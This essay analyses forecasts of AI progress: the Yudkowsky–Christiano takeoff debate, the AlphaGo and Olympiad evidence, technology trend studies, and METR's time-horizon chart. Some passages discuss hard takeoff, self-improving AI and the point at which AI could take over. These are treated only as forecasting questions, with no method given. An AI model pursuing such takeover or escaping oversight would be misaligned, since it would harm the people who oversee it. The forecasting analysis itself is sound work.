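Christiano's argument from history is an outside view in Kahneman's sense, because it uses other technologies as the reference class, while his argument about investment is an inside view. He needs both because the history shows how technologies usually develop, and the investment model explains why AI shouldn't be an exception.

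Even if Christiano is right to expect smooth progress by default, a smooth curve needn't be a straight line. He expected AI output to double every year for a while, then in six months, then in three, as AI took over the work of improving AI. His default therefore gives little support to a forecast that depends on today's rate holding.

Yudkowsky complained that Christiano's essay never argued for treating smooth progress as the default. In his reading, Christiano assumed it, found some reason why each exception didn't count, and then returned to the assumption. Yudkowsky argued that someone could write the same kind of essay with a sudden takeoff as the default and criticize the arguments for a slow one. His own list of exceptions to smooth progress included the first aeroplane, the first nuclear reactor, the protein-folding program AlphaFold 2 and the human species.

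The reactor is the clearest of these. In a chain reaction, each generation of neutrons is $k$ times as large as the one before, so $n$ generations multiply the original number by $k^n$. After 10,000 generations, a $k$ of 0.999 leaves about one neutron for every 22,000 at the start, while a $k$ of 1.001 multiplies the number by about 22,000. An engineer who charted $k$ while improving the design would see a smooth line through 1, with nothing to mark the point where the reactor starts to work. Yudkowsky thinks that AI improving itself could behave like this.

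Scott Alexander, who summarised the dispute in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), found the comparison between self-improving AI and a nuclear reactor confusing. A reactor has a threshold because neutrons get lost, but an AI keeps its last improvement while it looks for the next one. Alexander's point seems right for an AI working alone for an unlimited time, but it is less clear for one that has to compete with human researchers.

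Yudkowsky and Christiano argued longest about chimpanzees. Yudkowsky said that chimps have most of the same brain machinery as humans but haven't got a tenth of the way to the Moon. Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting chimps for their ability to build technology, so a small change could make them much better at it. Companies do select AI systems for usefulness, he argued, so they would already have made such a change. Alexander thought this reply showed that nobody should put much weight on the chimp example. Christiano's argument assumes that companies can tell which abilities will matter.

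Alexander called this kind of argument "reference class tennis," in which one side says AI will be slow because the Industrial Revolution was slow, and the other says it will be fast because the atomic bomb was fast. He mostly sided with Christiano, arguing that someone who has crossed a thousand miles of gently sloping plateau needs more evidence to expect a huge cliff just ahead than to expect more plateau.

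That is reasonable if the existence of the cliff is a matter of chance. Rob Bensinger, who took part in a later session with Christiano and colleagues, pointed out that whether some undiscovered algorithm can do science with few resources is a fact about the physical world. He was puzzled about how the low impact of most past innovations could bear on it. Past innovations are evidence for people who don't know whether such an algorithm exists, but the evidence is weak if the algorithm would be unlike earlier innovations. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about whether it would be.

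### What goes on the vertical axis

Yudkowsky and Christiano did not agree on what to measure. When Christiano proposed comparing the rate of AI progress from year to year, Yudkowsky asked, "What would even be the Y-axis on that graph?" Christiano suggested the computing power needed for a fixed task, or the quality or revenue achievable on a fixed budget. Yudkowsky replied that these would be cool to measure but were "not obviously" relevant to anything important.

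In the comments, the forecaster Matthew Barnett pointed out that OpenAI's GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend on a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, so GPT-3 was no surprise on that measure. Gwern replied that you couldn't tell from the scores why a model at 0.80 should be useful when one at 0.90 is largely useless. Gwern also argued that the trend hadn't continued by itself. Progress "is made out of stacked sigmoids", meaning S-shaped curves that each level off, so the trend continues only if somebody finds the next curve.

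Yudkowsky called the use of such charts a "shell game". In his view, abilities that people care about jump, somebody points to a smooth underlying trend, and the audience then expects the next abilities to arrive smoothly. Christiano thought this accusation was "totally bogus". He was happy to make gradualist predictions about jobs, revenue or any existing benchmark, and he invited Yudkowsky to propose something else if he disliked all of those.

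Christiano's offer is a good answer to the charge that gradualists hide behind obscure measures. But it doesn't identify a level on any trendline at which AI becomes able to take over, which is what Yudkowsky was asking for. Aschenbrenner's chart of effective compute doesn't either. However, doubters who pick out jumps afterwards are choosing their evidence as freely as someone who picks out a smooth line. Yudkowsky had trouble naming anything that his view predicted before the end of the world, and Christiano objected to him claiming past surprises as successes.

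### How far ahead of schedule was AlphaGo?

In 2016 AlphaGo, built by Google's AI company DeepMind, beat one of the world's best Go players. Yudkowsky saw this as a break in the trend, and Christiano worked out how large the break was.

Before AlphaGo, he said, Go programs had improved by about one stone a year since 1980. (A stone is a unit of playing strength, named after the handicap stones given to weaker players.) By 2012 the best programs were as strong as a good amateur. The first version of AlphaGo, about four years later, was four to five stones stronger, which was almost exactly on trend. One of those stones came from extra computing power.

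The result changes if one uses AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 successor that learned only by playing against itself. It was about 3,200 points above the 2012 programs on the Elo scale, which predicts how often one player will beat another. At the old rate of about 200 points a year, that gain would have taken 16 years instead of five.

| System and measure | Years ahead of the old trend |
| --- | --- |
| First AlphaGo, in stones | 0 to 1 |
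| First AlphaGo, without the extra computing power | −1 to 0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, in stones, without the extra computing power | about 6 |
| AlphaGo Zero, in Elo | 11 |
| AlphaGo Zero, in Elo, without the extra computing power | 9 |

Christiano finally guessed about ten years, which he conceded was "just a lot bigger" than the five he had first allowed. Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had chosen stones as a "hindsightful metric" to make AlphaGo look predictable. Christiano answered that each of his stones stood for a fixed amount of Elo, and that the Go graph he had posted was from 2014.

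That answers the charge of hindsight, but the early part of the line is uncertain. According to Grace (2020), *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, early programs rarely played in tournaments and so had no ratings, which means the only evidence of their strength is experts' estimates. Progress was also less steady than the average suggests. Faster processors did little for Go programs between about 2000 and 2006, until a new search method could make use of them, according to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*. This fits Gwern's picture of stacked sigmoids.

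Yudkowsky guessed that a chart of chess programs' strength would jump with Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, and again with DeepMind's programs. But AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* examined Swedish ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and found no jump equal to more than ten years of ordinary progress. The largest notable jump, in 2008, equaled four years of progress.

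A commenter on Alexander's blog thought the Go calculation showed why the whole approach was useless. Progress would look continuous if one measured only Elo in Go, inside DeepMind, for the four years that mattered, however sudden it seemed to everyone else. Some choice of measure, group and dates will always yield a roughly straight line. This is a strong objection to lines people draw afterwards, but a weaker one to a line somebody published in advance and did not revise.

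The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the general form of the problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He defined a thing as "grue" if it is examined before a chosen future date and is green, or is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the same observations fit two rules that predict different colours for emeralds first examined after that date. The past regularity doesn't show which description to project, a problem Goodman called the new riddle of induction. His solution was to prefer terms that people have already used in successful predictions. By that standard, Elo is a decent measure of playing strength, while a new index of "general AI capability" does not yet have such a record.

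### The bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for a question they disagreed on that would be settled before the end of the world. They found one in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students with six very hard problems. Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). They would bet on whether an AI built before one of the contests from 2022 to 2025 could win a gold medal there under contest conditions. Christiano put the probability at 8% and Yudkowsky put it at 16%. Christiano had started at 4% or less, and raised his estimate after looking through old contests and noticing that solving four problems was sometimes enough for gold.

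They bet credibility, measured in bits. If the AI succeeded, Yudkowsky would gain $\log_2(0.16/0.08) = 1$ bit, so an observer who had trusted them equally should now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. If it failed, Christiano would gain $\log_2(0.92/0.84) \approx 0.13$ bits.

In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved the first five problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), scoring 35 points out of 42, enough for gold. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* quotes an OpenAI researcher who forecast in 2021 that AI would score 30% on the much easier MATH benchmark by July 2025, and who thought everyone else was too optimistic. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Google announced a gold that Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, described as official. Willison (2025), in a blog post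 of the same title, noted that both systems had the same score and failed on problem 6. Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won their bet.

One bit is weak evidence, and both men had thought a gold unlikely. Traders on a public prediction market deserve more credit than either man, because they had put the chance at 58% before one trader bet it down to 40%. Luck also played a part. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* points out that the five solved problems were all significantly easier than the hardest one an earlier Google system solved in 2024. Christiano had separately given a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, and neither of the 2025 systems did.

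The bet had even less to do with trendlines. Christiano wrote beforehand that it would reveal little about extrapolation, because automated theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate. But he said losing would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. These are large updates from one contest, each roughly doubling the odds.

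Two looser forecasts from the 2021 chat are at least as informative. Christiano guessed that Codex, OpenAI's new coding model, would soon earn under $10 million a year and then double its income annually. At that rate it would earn at most a few hundred million dollars a year by 2026, and AI coding tools now earn billions. Yudkowsky didn't predict this either, since he had said that neither five years of stagnation nor a massive leap within two would greatly surprise him. Christiano also expected Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to lose ground to other AI companies as competition reduced its margins. Nvidia instead became the most valuable company in the world. One company's share price is weak evidence, but Christiano based this forecast on the same idea that made him expect smooth progress, that nobody keeps a large lead in a crowded field.

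### Failed predictions and low interest rates

Skeptics have their own outside views, and the most common one starts from the record of people who predicted AGI. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes an earlier forecast based on a trendline. The historian Henry Adams worked out how fast coal extraction was doubling, extended the law to human thought, and in 1909 predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

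Fisher and Severini conclude that people who expect AI to transform society carry a heavy burden of argument. That conclusion is fair for those who call the outcome inevitable, such as the writer Vernor Vinge, who claimed in 1983 that the process leading to it couldn't be predicted and was "not important". It's less clear that it's fair for someone who only offers a probability.

One reply is that every forecast of a first event fails until the event happens, so a run of failures is what one would see whether AGI was close or far away. This is true, but the failures still count for something. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for an event that has never happened, puts the chance of success within the next $m$ trials after $n$ failures at

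$$\frac{m}{n+m+1}.$$

If each year since the field began in 1956 counts as a trial, then in 2023 the chance of AGI within five years was 5/73, or about 7%. If each order of magnitude of effective compute counts as a trial instead, the field had gone through 25 of them without success, and the five more that Aschenbrenner predicts arrive by the end of 2027, then the chance is 5/31, or 16%, more than twice as high for the same record of failure.

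Advocates also reply that Simon and Adams had much weaker evidence than exists today. This is surely true of the coal data. But Kahneman's textbook team would also have said their case was different, so advocates should explain which difference matters and why.

The second argument asks what investors expect. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish made it in *AGI and the EMH* in 2023. (EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what is known.) In a simple version of the standard model, the real interest rate is

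$$r = \rho + \theta g + \delta,$$

where $\rho$ measures people's impatience, $g$ is the growth of consumption, $\theta$ is how strongly they prefer to even out their spending over time, and $\delta$ is the yearly risk that everyone dies. People who expect to be far richer soon have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. Good and bad outcomes from AGI should therefore both push rates up. With $\rho$ at 1% and $\theta$ at 1, growth of 2% gives a rate of 3%, while growth of 30% gives 31%. A 5% yearly risk of extinction would add five points. In early 2023, long-term real rates in the United States were below 2%. The three economists concluded that markets did not expect AGI of either kind in the next 30 years.

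The argument is attractive because it avoids disputes about chips and data, and because bond traders lose money when they are wrong. But markets can react late. In the 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky had already complained that they were slow to respond to Covid and the American mortgage crisis, and asked why anyone should expect wise investors to make the effects of AI early and smooth. A wrong price is also hard to correct, because a trader who bets against long-term bonds profits only if others come to agree while money is still useful. Some people who expect AI to take their jobs may also save more, which would push rates down.

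Low interest rates were decent evidence that most investors in 2023 weren't planning for AGI. They were weaker evidence about AGI itself, because few of those investors had studied the question.

### Naming the evidence instead

There are at least four "outside views" on AGI: other technologies developed smoothly, measures of AI have risen steadily, past predictions of AGI have failed, and markets aren't expecting it. They support different forecasts. In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010), Yudkowsky argued that this kind of disagreement tends to end the discussion, because each person picks a different reference class and one calls theirs the outside view, dismissing any discussion of how the case works as error-prone inside-view reasoning. He accepted the method for cases that closely resemble past ones, such as a student's tenth essay, but objected to applying it to something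 new and then refusing to argue about the resemblance.

In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo suggested that people stop using the phrase "outside view" and instead name their method and evidence. People had come to use the phrase for comparing a case with past frequencies, but also for extending trends, deferring to experts, averaging several models, correcting for a suspected bias and distrusting weird conclusions. Psychologists had good evidence that the first of these improves forecasts, and the others gained credibility by sharing its name.

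The advice is useful because it makes each claim testable. If Christiano means that heavily funded technologies usually improve gradually, critics can list the exceptions. To test an advocate's claim that training compute will keep growing as it has, researchers can count how many similar trends lasted, as they have done for solar panels and dozens of other technologies.

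## Solar power, air speed and the record of trend forecasts outside AI

Solar power is a favourite example among people who trust trendlines. The International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes an annual *World Energy Outlook* that projects how much solar capacity the world will install. Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, plotted these projections against actual installations. In his chart, installations climb steeply, while the projections branch off and run roughly flat. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why does the IEA always underestimate solar energy's rapid growth?* (2017) quotes Hoekstra's complaint that every outlook since 2002 had "assumed the sector would hardly grow or even contract".

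A colleague of Hoekstra's describes the pattern in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*. Each year the IEA raised its starting point to match the latest figures, and each year it projected that installations would stay at about that level. ScienceAlert, pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) and TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035* reported these projections, in gigawatts (GW) of new capacity a year:

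| Date of projection | What the IEA projected |
| --- | --- |
| Early 2016 | about 50 GW a year, levelling off and declining from 2017 |
| 2018 | a decline to 90 GW a year by 2035 |
| 2025 | an average of 540 to 650 GW a year until 2035, depending on the scenario |

The world added 553 GW of solar capacity in 2024, according to PV Tech's *World adds 553GW of solar capacity in 2024 as energy demand grows*. That is six times what the 2018 outlook projected for 2035.

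The IEA's explanation is that these aren't forecasts. Carbon Brief's *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals* describes the outlook's scenarios as "representing different possible futures", and each scenario depends on its assumptions. The lower one in the 2025 outlook counts only policies that governments already have in place, according to pv magazine. If governments adopt new policies, its number can turn out far too low even though nobody made a mistake.

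This defence is only partly convincing. New policies can hurt solar power as well as help it, yet the errors kept falling in the same direction. The IEA also publishes shorter-term reports that it does call forecasts. In 2021 it raised its forecast for wind and solar growth by 25% after just six months (Evans, 2021, *‘Exceptional new normal’*).

The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir offered a social explanation in Quartz's *Is solar power getting cheaper?* Experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they forecast that a cost will fall by 80% in ten years, even though the cost of solar power has fallen that fast. This supports the weak reading of step 5 of the trendline argument, that sounding absurd is poor evidence against a forecast.

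The IEA has a better case for forecasting flat annual solar additions now than it used to. Additions grew by 30% in 2024, according to TaiyangNews, but by about 10% in 2025, when they passed 600 GW. China installed more than half of the 2025 total, and PV Tech's *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA* reports that developers there were hurrying to finish projects before the rules changed. In November 2026 the IEA forecast another 3,600 GW for 2026 to 2031, which is 600 GW a year if the period includes both 2026 and 2031.

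Growth in solar power also has a calculable limit. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, work out that at current growth rates solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036, so the growth must slow before then. Solar growth couldn't have continued forever in 2005 either, but that would have been a bad reason to expect little growth by 2024.

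### A line that stopped

The official air speed record rose for seventy years and then stopped. These are some of the aircraft that held it:

| Date | Aircraft | Engine | Speed (km/h) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 1906 | Santos-Dumont 14-bis | piston | 41 |
| September 1913 | Deperdussin Monocoque | piston | 192 |
| November 1923 | Curtiss R2C-1 | piston | 429 |
| April 1939 | Messerschmitt Me 209 V1 | piston | 755 |
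| November 1945 | Gloster Meteor F Mk.4 | turbojet | 976 |
| March 1956 | Fairey Delta 2 | turbojet | 1,822 |
| May 1965 | Lockheed YF-12A | turbojet | 3,332 |
| July 1976 | Lockheed SR-71 Blackbird | turbojet | 3,530 |

Between 1945 and 1965, the air speed record doubled about every 11 years. It has risen by 6% since 1965, and not at all since 1976. Extending the earlier trend in 1965 would have predicted a record of about 160,000 km/h by now, four times the speed needed to escape the Earth's gravity.

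The long rise in air speed combined two shorter ones, the first from propellers and the second from jets. Propellers work badly once their tips approach the speed of sound, and the fastest speed for a piston aircraft in level flight was 855 km/h in 2017, only 13% above the 1939 figure. Jet engines took over from propellers, which fits Gwern's picture of progress as a stack of sigmoids. Jets also have difficulties at high speed. At 3.2 times the speed of sound, air slowing down in the engine's intake heats up to nearly 400°C before it reaches the compressor.

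Scott Alexander, who uses the air speed record and the solar projections in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, writes that the last engine type reached its limit and that nobody had the economic or regulatory will to develop a better one. (The essay calls that last type the ramjet. The SR-71's engines were turbojets, although at top speed a good deal of the air bypassed the core and burned in the afterburner, somewhat as in a ramjet.)

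The record probably stopped rising more because of a lack of will to build faster aircraft than because of physical limits. The American air force retired the SR-71 for good in 1998 without announcing a faster successor. The crewed X-15 rocket plane had reached 7,274 km/h in 1967, and an uncrewed NASA aircraft with an air-breathing engine reached about 10,900 km/h in 2004. Neither counts toward the record, which is for crewed aircraft with air-breathing engines, so the date at which the trend stopped depends partly on which aircraft are included.

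Alexander's essay also mentions birth rates. In countries where birth rates were falling, the United Nations kept projecting that the decline would soon slow, but it continued at about the same pace. Alexander thinks South Korea's birth rate may have levelled off, while Colombia's and Chile's are still falling.

Examples like these show that experts can predict the end of a trend much too early, and that trends do end. They can't show how often either happens, because people chose the examples after seeing the outcomes.

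Nuclear power shows how much the choice of technology matters. Farmer and Lafond (2015) note in *How predictable is technological progress?* that forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by about a factor of three for several decades. Nuclear power generally became more expensive, and coal prices have shown no long-term trend in 150 years. An essayist who wrote about nuclear power instead of solar could conclude that energy experts are far too optimistic.

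### Testing many trends at once

The remedy is to apply the same forecasting rule to a large set of technologies. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) did this for six proposed laws of progress, using data on 62 technologies. One was a general form of Moore's law, in which costs fall exponentially with time. The most accurate was Wright's law, in which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The two usually give similar forecasts, because production tends to grow exponentially too. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one law's forecast is badly off, the other's usually errs in the same direction by a similar amount.

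Farmer and Lafond asked how much error to expect in a forecast. They started with cost records for 66 technologies, including transistors, DNA sequencing, polystyrene and Japanese beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. Then they used *hindcasting*, which means making forecasts from points in the past and checking them against later data. At each point, they calculated the average rate of change over the latest six years of data and extended it for up to 20 years. This produced 6,391 forecasts to compare with what happened.

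They model the logarithm of cost, $y_t$, as a random walk with drift:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average yearly change and $n_t$ is a random shock, whose typical size is $K$. Shocks in this model are permanent. If a breakthrough makes solar panels 20% cheaper this year, next year's fall starts from the lower price, and the price has no tendency to return to the old trendline.

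A forecast therefore goes wrong for two reasons. New shocks pile up over the $\tau$ years of the forecast, which adds $\tau$ to the squared error. The forecaster has also estimated the slope from only $m$ yearly changes, and any mistake in the slope grows with every year ahead, which adds $\tau^2/m$. In units of $K$, the standard deviation of the error is

$$\sqrt{\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}}.$$

With a record of seven yearly changes, this is 1.07 one year ahead, 2.51 four years ahead and 4.93 ten years ahead. The slope becomes the larger source of error once the forecast covers more years than the record.

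The practical effect depends on how noisy the technology is. I applied the formula below to three of Farmer and Lafond's technologies, forecasting four years ahead from seven yearly changes. The last column divides the error by the yearly rate of improvement to show roughly how early or late the technology would reach a predicted level.

| Technology | Yearly improvement ($\lvert\mu\rvert$) | Typical shock ($K$) | Cost too high or low by a factor of | Early or late by |
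| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.24 | 1.8 | 1.2 years |
| Solar modules | 0.10 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 3.8 years |
| DNA sequencing | 0.84 | 0.83 | 8 | 2.5 years |

These are one-standard-deviation errors, so about a third of forecasts should miss by more. The real errors are larger than the simple formula implies. The forecaster also has to estimate $K$, which multiplies the squared error by $(m-1)/(m-3)$, or 1.5 when $m$ is 7. Even after that correction, the squared errors in the data were about twice the predicted size. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to shocks that tend to persist from one year to the next. When they added a parameter for that persistence, the model matched the errors well. The match is less impressive because they chose the parameter's value to fit those errors, but a single value worked for nearly every horizon up to 20 years.

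The result is encouraging for trend extrapolation. Some trends broke, but the breaks were "not so large and so common" as to make forecasting useless. Forecasts improved with more years of data, as expected if the underlying rates were fairly stable. There was some evidence that progress was slower than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years, though few of the records were long enough to test this.

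Farmer and Lafond kept 53 technologies and dropped 13 others, including nuclear electricity, crude oil and petrol, because the full record showed no clear improvement. A forecaster partway through the record wouldn't have known which ones to drop. A technology that improved for a decade and then got worse could be excluded this way, so the study probably makes improvement trends look somewhat more durable than they are. Farmer and Lafond report that their basic results don't change much when they remove or include various data, which reduces this concern but doesn't eliminate it.

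The method has also made at least one real forecast that can now be checked. Solar modules cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, and Farmer and Lafond expected the price to keep falling by about 10% a year, with a 5% chance that it would be no lower in 2030 than in 2013. At that rate it would have reached roughly $0.30 by 2023. Baumgärtner and Farmer put the 2023 cost at about $0.26. They also report that renewable costs have typically stayed within the method's 95% forecast ranges, although Farmer helped devise the method and is not a neutral judge of it.

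### Extrapolation against expert opinion

Farmer and Lafond didn't test any experts, so none of this shows that trend lines beat experts. They recommend using both. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared the two directly in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They took surveys in which experts had given ranges for future energy costs, generated forecasts from four models based on Moore's or Wright's law, and compared both with actual costs in 2019. The six technologies were nuclear electricity, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of equipment for making hydrogen (CORDIS, *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*).

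The models' central forecasts were closer than the experts' to the actual cost for five of the six technologies, and their 90% ranges contained the actual cost much more often. But both sets of central forecasts underestimated how far costs would fall for five of the six. Meng and colleagues suspect that new policies and market forces had changed the whole energy sector in ways that neither past data nor expert opinion had captured.

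Winning five of six comparisons is weak evidence that the models forecast better than experts. If the two approaches were equally good and the technologies independent, the models would still win at least five comparisons 11% of the time. But the technologies weren't independent, since the same climate policies affected most of them. The forecasts also extended no more than ten years ahead. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* itself warns against concluding that models beat experts in most cases.

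For costs in 2030, the experts again generally gave narrower ranges than the models, so they seem to be overconfident as well as too cautious about progress. Corrections to expert forecasts can be large. Between 2015 and 2020, wind power experts halved the costs they expected for 2050, according to *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*.

For forecasting the cost of an energy technology over a decade or less, simple extrapolation seems to be a better starting point than a survey of experts. But its forecasts have wide error bars, which the slogan "trust the trendlines" leaves out.

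### Applying the record to AI

Some of the quantities behind AI progress are closely related to those in these studies. Farmer and Lafond's data include transistors, memory chips and hard drives, so their results directly support the expectation that computing hardware will keep getting cheaper. But the largest training runs have grown mostly through increased spending, which is more like the growth of solar installations than the fall in the cost of a solar panel.

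Forecasts of this sort of growth have a weaker record. In *The need for better statistical testing in data-driven energy technology modeling*, Baumgartner, Way and colleagues found overfitting, selective use of data and ad hoc assumptions in several energy forecasts, and criticized in detail a recent model of how fast solar and wind power would spread.

Moore's law ties falling costs to time, while Wright's law ties them to cumulative production. The two are hard to tell apart while production grows exponentially, but their forecasts diverge once it slows. Baumgärtner and Farmer's central forecast for solar electricity in 2050 is about $8 per megawatt-hour if costs fall with time, and $12 to $15 if they fall with production and production slows plausibly. AI has the same ambiguity because spending, computing power and ability have risen together. If progress depends on spending, a forecast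 based on time alone will be too optimistic once spending slows, as Aschenbrenner expects it to.

Baumgärtner and Farmer's work on wind power shows how a steady fall in total cost can hide a coming slowdown. The cost of turbines has fallen by about 4% a year, but the other costs of a wind farm, such as installation, haven't fallen, perhaps because bigger turbines are harder to put up. As turbines get cheaper, those other costs make up more of the total, and Baumgärtner and Farmer expect the cost of wind electricity to level off at around $35 per megawatt-hour. Research could work the same way. If AI made coding almost instant but experiments took as long as before, a project would still take at least as long as its experiments. In the early years, the total alone would show steady improvement and no sign of that limit.

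Solar power and air speed differ from AI capability most in their units. Farmer and Lafond call the search for units that keep the same meaning over time a "ubiquitous problem", and give television sets as a bad case, since a set today is far better than one from decades ago. Kilowatt-hours and kilometres per hour are good units because they mean the same thing in any year. AI capability has no such unit. A test score can double because a model learned twice as much, or because the test contained many questions just beyond the previous model's reach. Taking the logarithm of the score doesn't help, because a straight line on one scale can be a curve on another, and there is no objective basis for choosing between them.

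Solar forecasts don't need step 4 of the trendline argument either. A forecast that panels will cost ten cents per watt is correct if they reach that price, and nobody has to argue about whether that price amounts to something else. For AI, measuring tasks by how long they take a skilled person is one way to make the vertical axis more meaningful, since the units are at least hours.

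## METR's time-horizon graph and what its vertical axis measures

Advocates of short timelines now most often point to a chart from the evaluation organisation METR. The horizontal axis shows when a company released an AI model. The vertical axis shows the model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. On a logarithmic scale, the points have climbed along a roughly straight line since 2019. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report that the New York Times compared the chart to Moore's law, and that the chart helped prompt calls for a slowdown in AI development from people such as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders.

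### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with mostly software tasks that a computer can score. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) used about 170 of them: 66 that take a person 30 seconds or less, 97 that take between about a minute and 30 hours, and seven AI research problems that take at least eight hours. The easier tasks include looking up a fact on Wikipedia, and the harder ones training a small AI system. METR later enlarged the suite to 228 tasks.

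METR then pays software engineers and similar professionals to attempt each task, and times them. It takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, so one hour and four hours give two hours. For 29% of the 228 tasks, METR had no usable times and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

Each AI model attempts each task about eight times, and every attempt either passes or fails. METR ignores how long the AI takes, which is usually much less than a person needs.

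Finally, METR fits a curve to each model's results. If a task takes a person time $t$, the model's chance of success is

$$p(t) = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The fit chooses $h$ and $\beta$ to match the passes and failures as closely as possible. When $t = h$, the chance of success is $\sigma(0)$, or 50%, so $h$ is the time horizon. The value of $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that models reached 80% success only on tasks about five times shorter than $h$, which corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 0.86. A model with a one-hour time horizon would then do this well:

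| Time the task takes a person | Model's chance of success |
| --- | --- |
| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 64% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 36% |
| 5 hours | 20% |

A model with a one-hour time horizon fails one in five tasks that take a person 12 minutes, and it sometimes succeeds at tasks that take a person most of a day.

METR uses release dates only to plot the finished estimates, not to make these fits, so the method does not force the points onto a line. Even so, the time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025. The newest model in the March 2025 paper, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of about one hour.

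### Extending the line to a month of work

METR's usual milestone is a working month, or 167 hours. Getting there from one hour takes $\log_2 167 \approx 7.4$ doublings. At seven months per doubling, that would take 52 months from March 2025, until mid-2029. The paper's range was late 2028 to early 2031.

The projected date depends heavily on the doubling time, which has changed. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put it at about 3.6 months in METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. At that rate, 7.4 doublings take 27 months, and the month-long horizon arrives in mid-2027.

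The faster rate had some support before then. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's first enlarged suite, calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year (doubling every 3.6 months), up from about threefold before 2024. The case for a faster trend initially rested on six data points, and the larger suite strengthened it. The post predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets. METR's November figure shows no sign of a slowdown yet.

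This is a fair test of the original trendline because METR published it in advance. A horizon of one hour in March 2025, doubling every seven months, would have reached about seven hours by November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues found horizons of up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks. The change in tasks makes the comparison rough, but the gap is large. People who trusted the trendline correctly expected growth to continue but underestimated its speed, and doubters who expected growth to fade were further off.

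A month-long horizon on software tasks isn't AGI, however, so the extrapolation still needs step 4 of the trendline argument.

### Too few points, and the wrong destination

In a combative forum post, *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, Cole Wyeth (2025) accepted METR's work but objected to how people interpreted it. Wyeth argued that AGI would have to be able to invent important new ideas, and thought this takes people at least a month, perhaps as long as a PhD thesis. Wyeth therefore took the trend to suggest human-level AI between 2030 and 2040, rather than the superintelligence before 2030 that many readers of the chart expected.

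Wyeth was right that the choice of endpoint is a separate argument. But a much harder endpoint adds only a few years if the trend holds. A four-year PhD is 48 working months, which is 5.6 doublings beyond a one-month horizon. At seven months per doubling, that adds a little over three years and puts the date in late 2032. At 3.6 months per doubling, the date is early 2029. To get to 2040, Wyeth needs either a slower trend or a reason why long horizons on METR's kind of task wouldn't be enough.

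*AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI progress speeds up dramatically. One of its authors commented that the graph was a slight relief. The author's median date for AGI had moved from 2027 to 2028, though mostly for reasons other than the graph.

Wyeth anticipates the reply that AI only has to become good at AI research, and the rest will follow. Wyeth answers that this is "no longer a straight-lines-on-graphs argument", because any help that AI gave its developers between 2023 and 2025 is already part of the measured rate. Wyeth also calls the reply circular, because coding assistants speed up trial and error, which brings AGI closer only if trial and error leads to AGI.

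A commenter denied that the reasoning was circular, pointing out that trial and error had produced machines that could talk and write programs in about five years. The commenter thought that anyone who expected this progress to stop now had the burden of proof. Five years of results are a good reason to expect further improvement, but they don't show how much improvement AGI requires. That was the point in dispute, so the commenter needed to give an argument about it as much as Wyeth did.

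Wyeth's simplest objection was that the line had few points. *How to game the METR plot* (2025) similarly found that METR's suite contained only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range of the best models' time horizons during 2025. If a model passes half of 14 independent tasks, the standard error on its success rate is 13 percentage points. Testing more models does little to reduce this error, since they all attempt the same 14 tasks.

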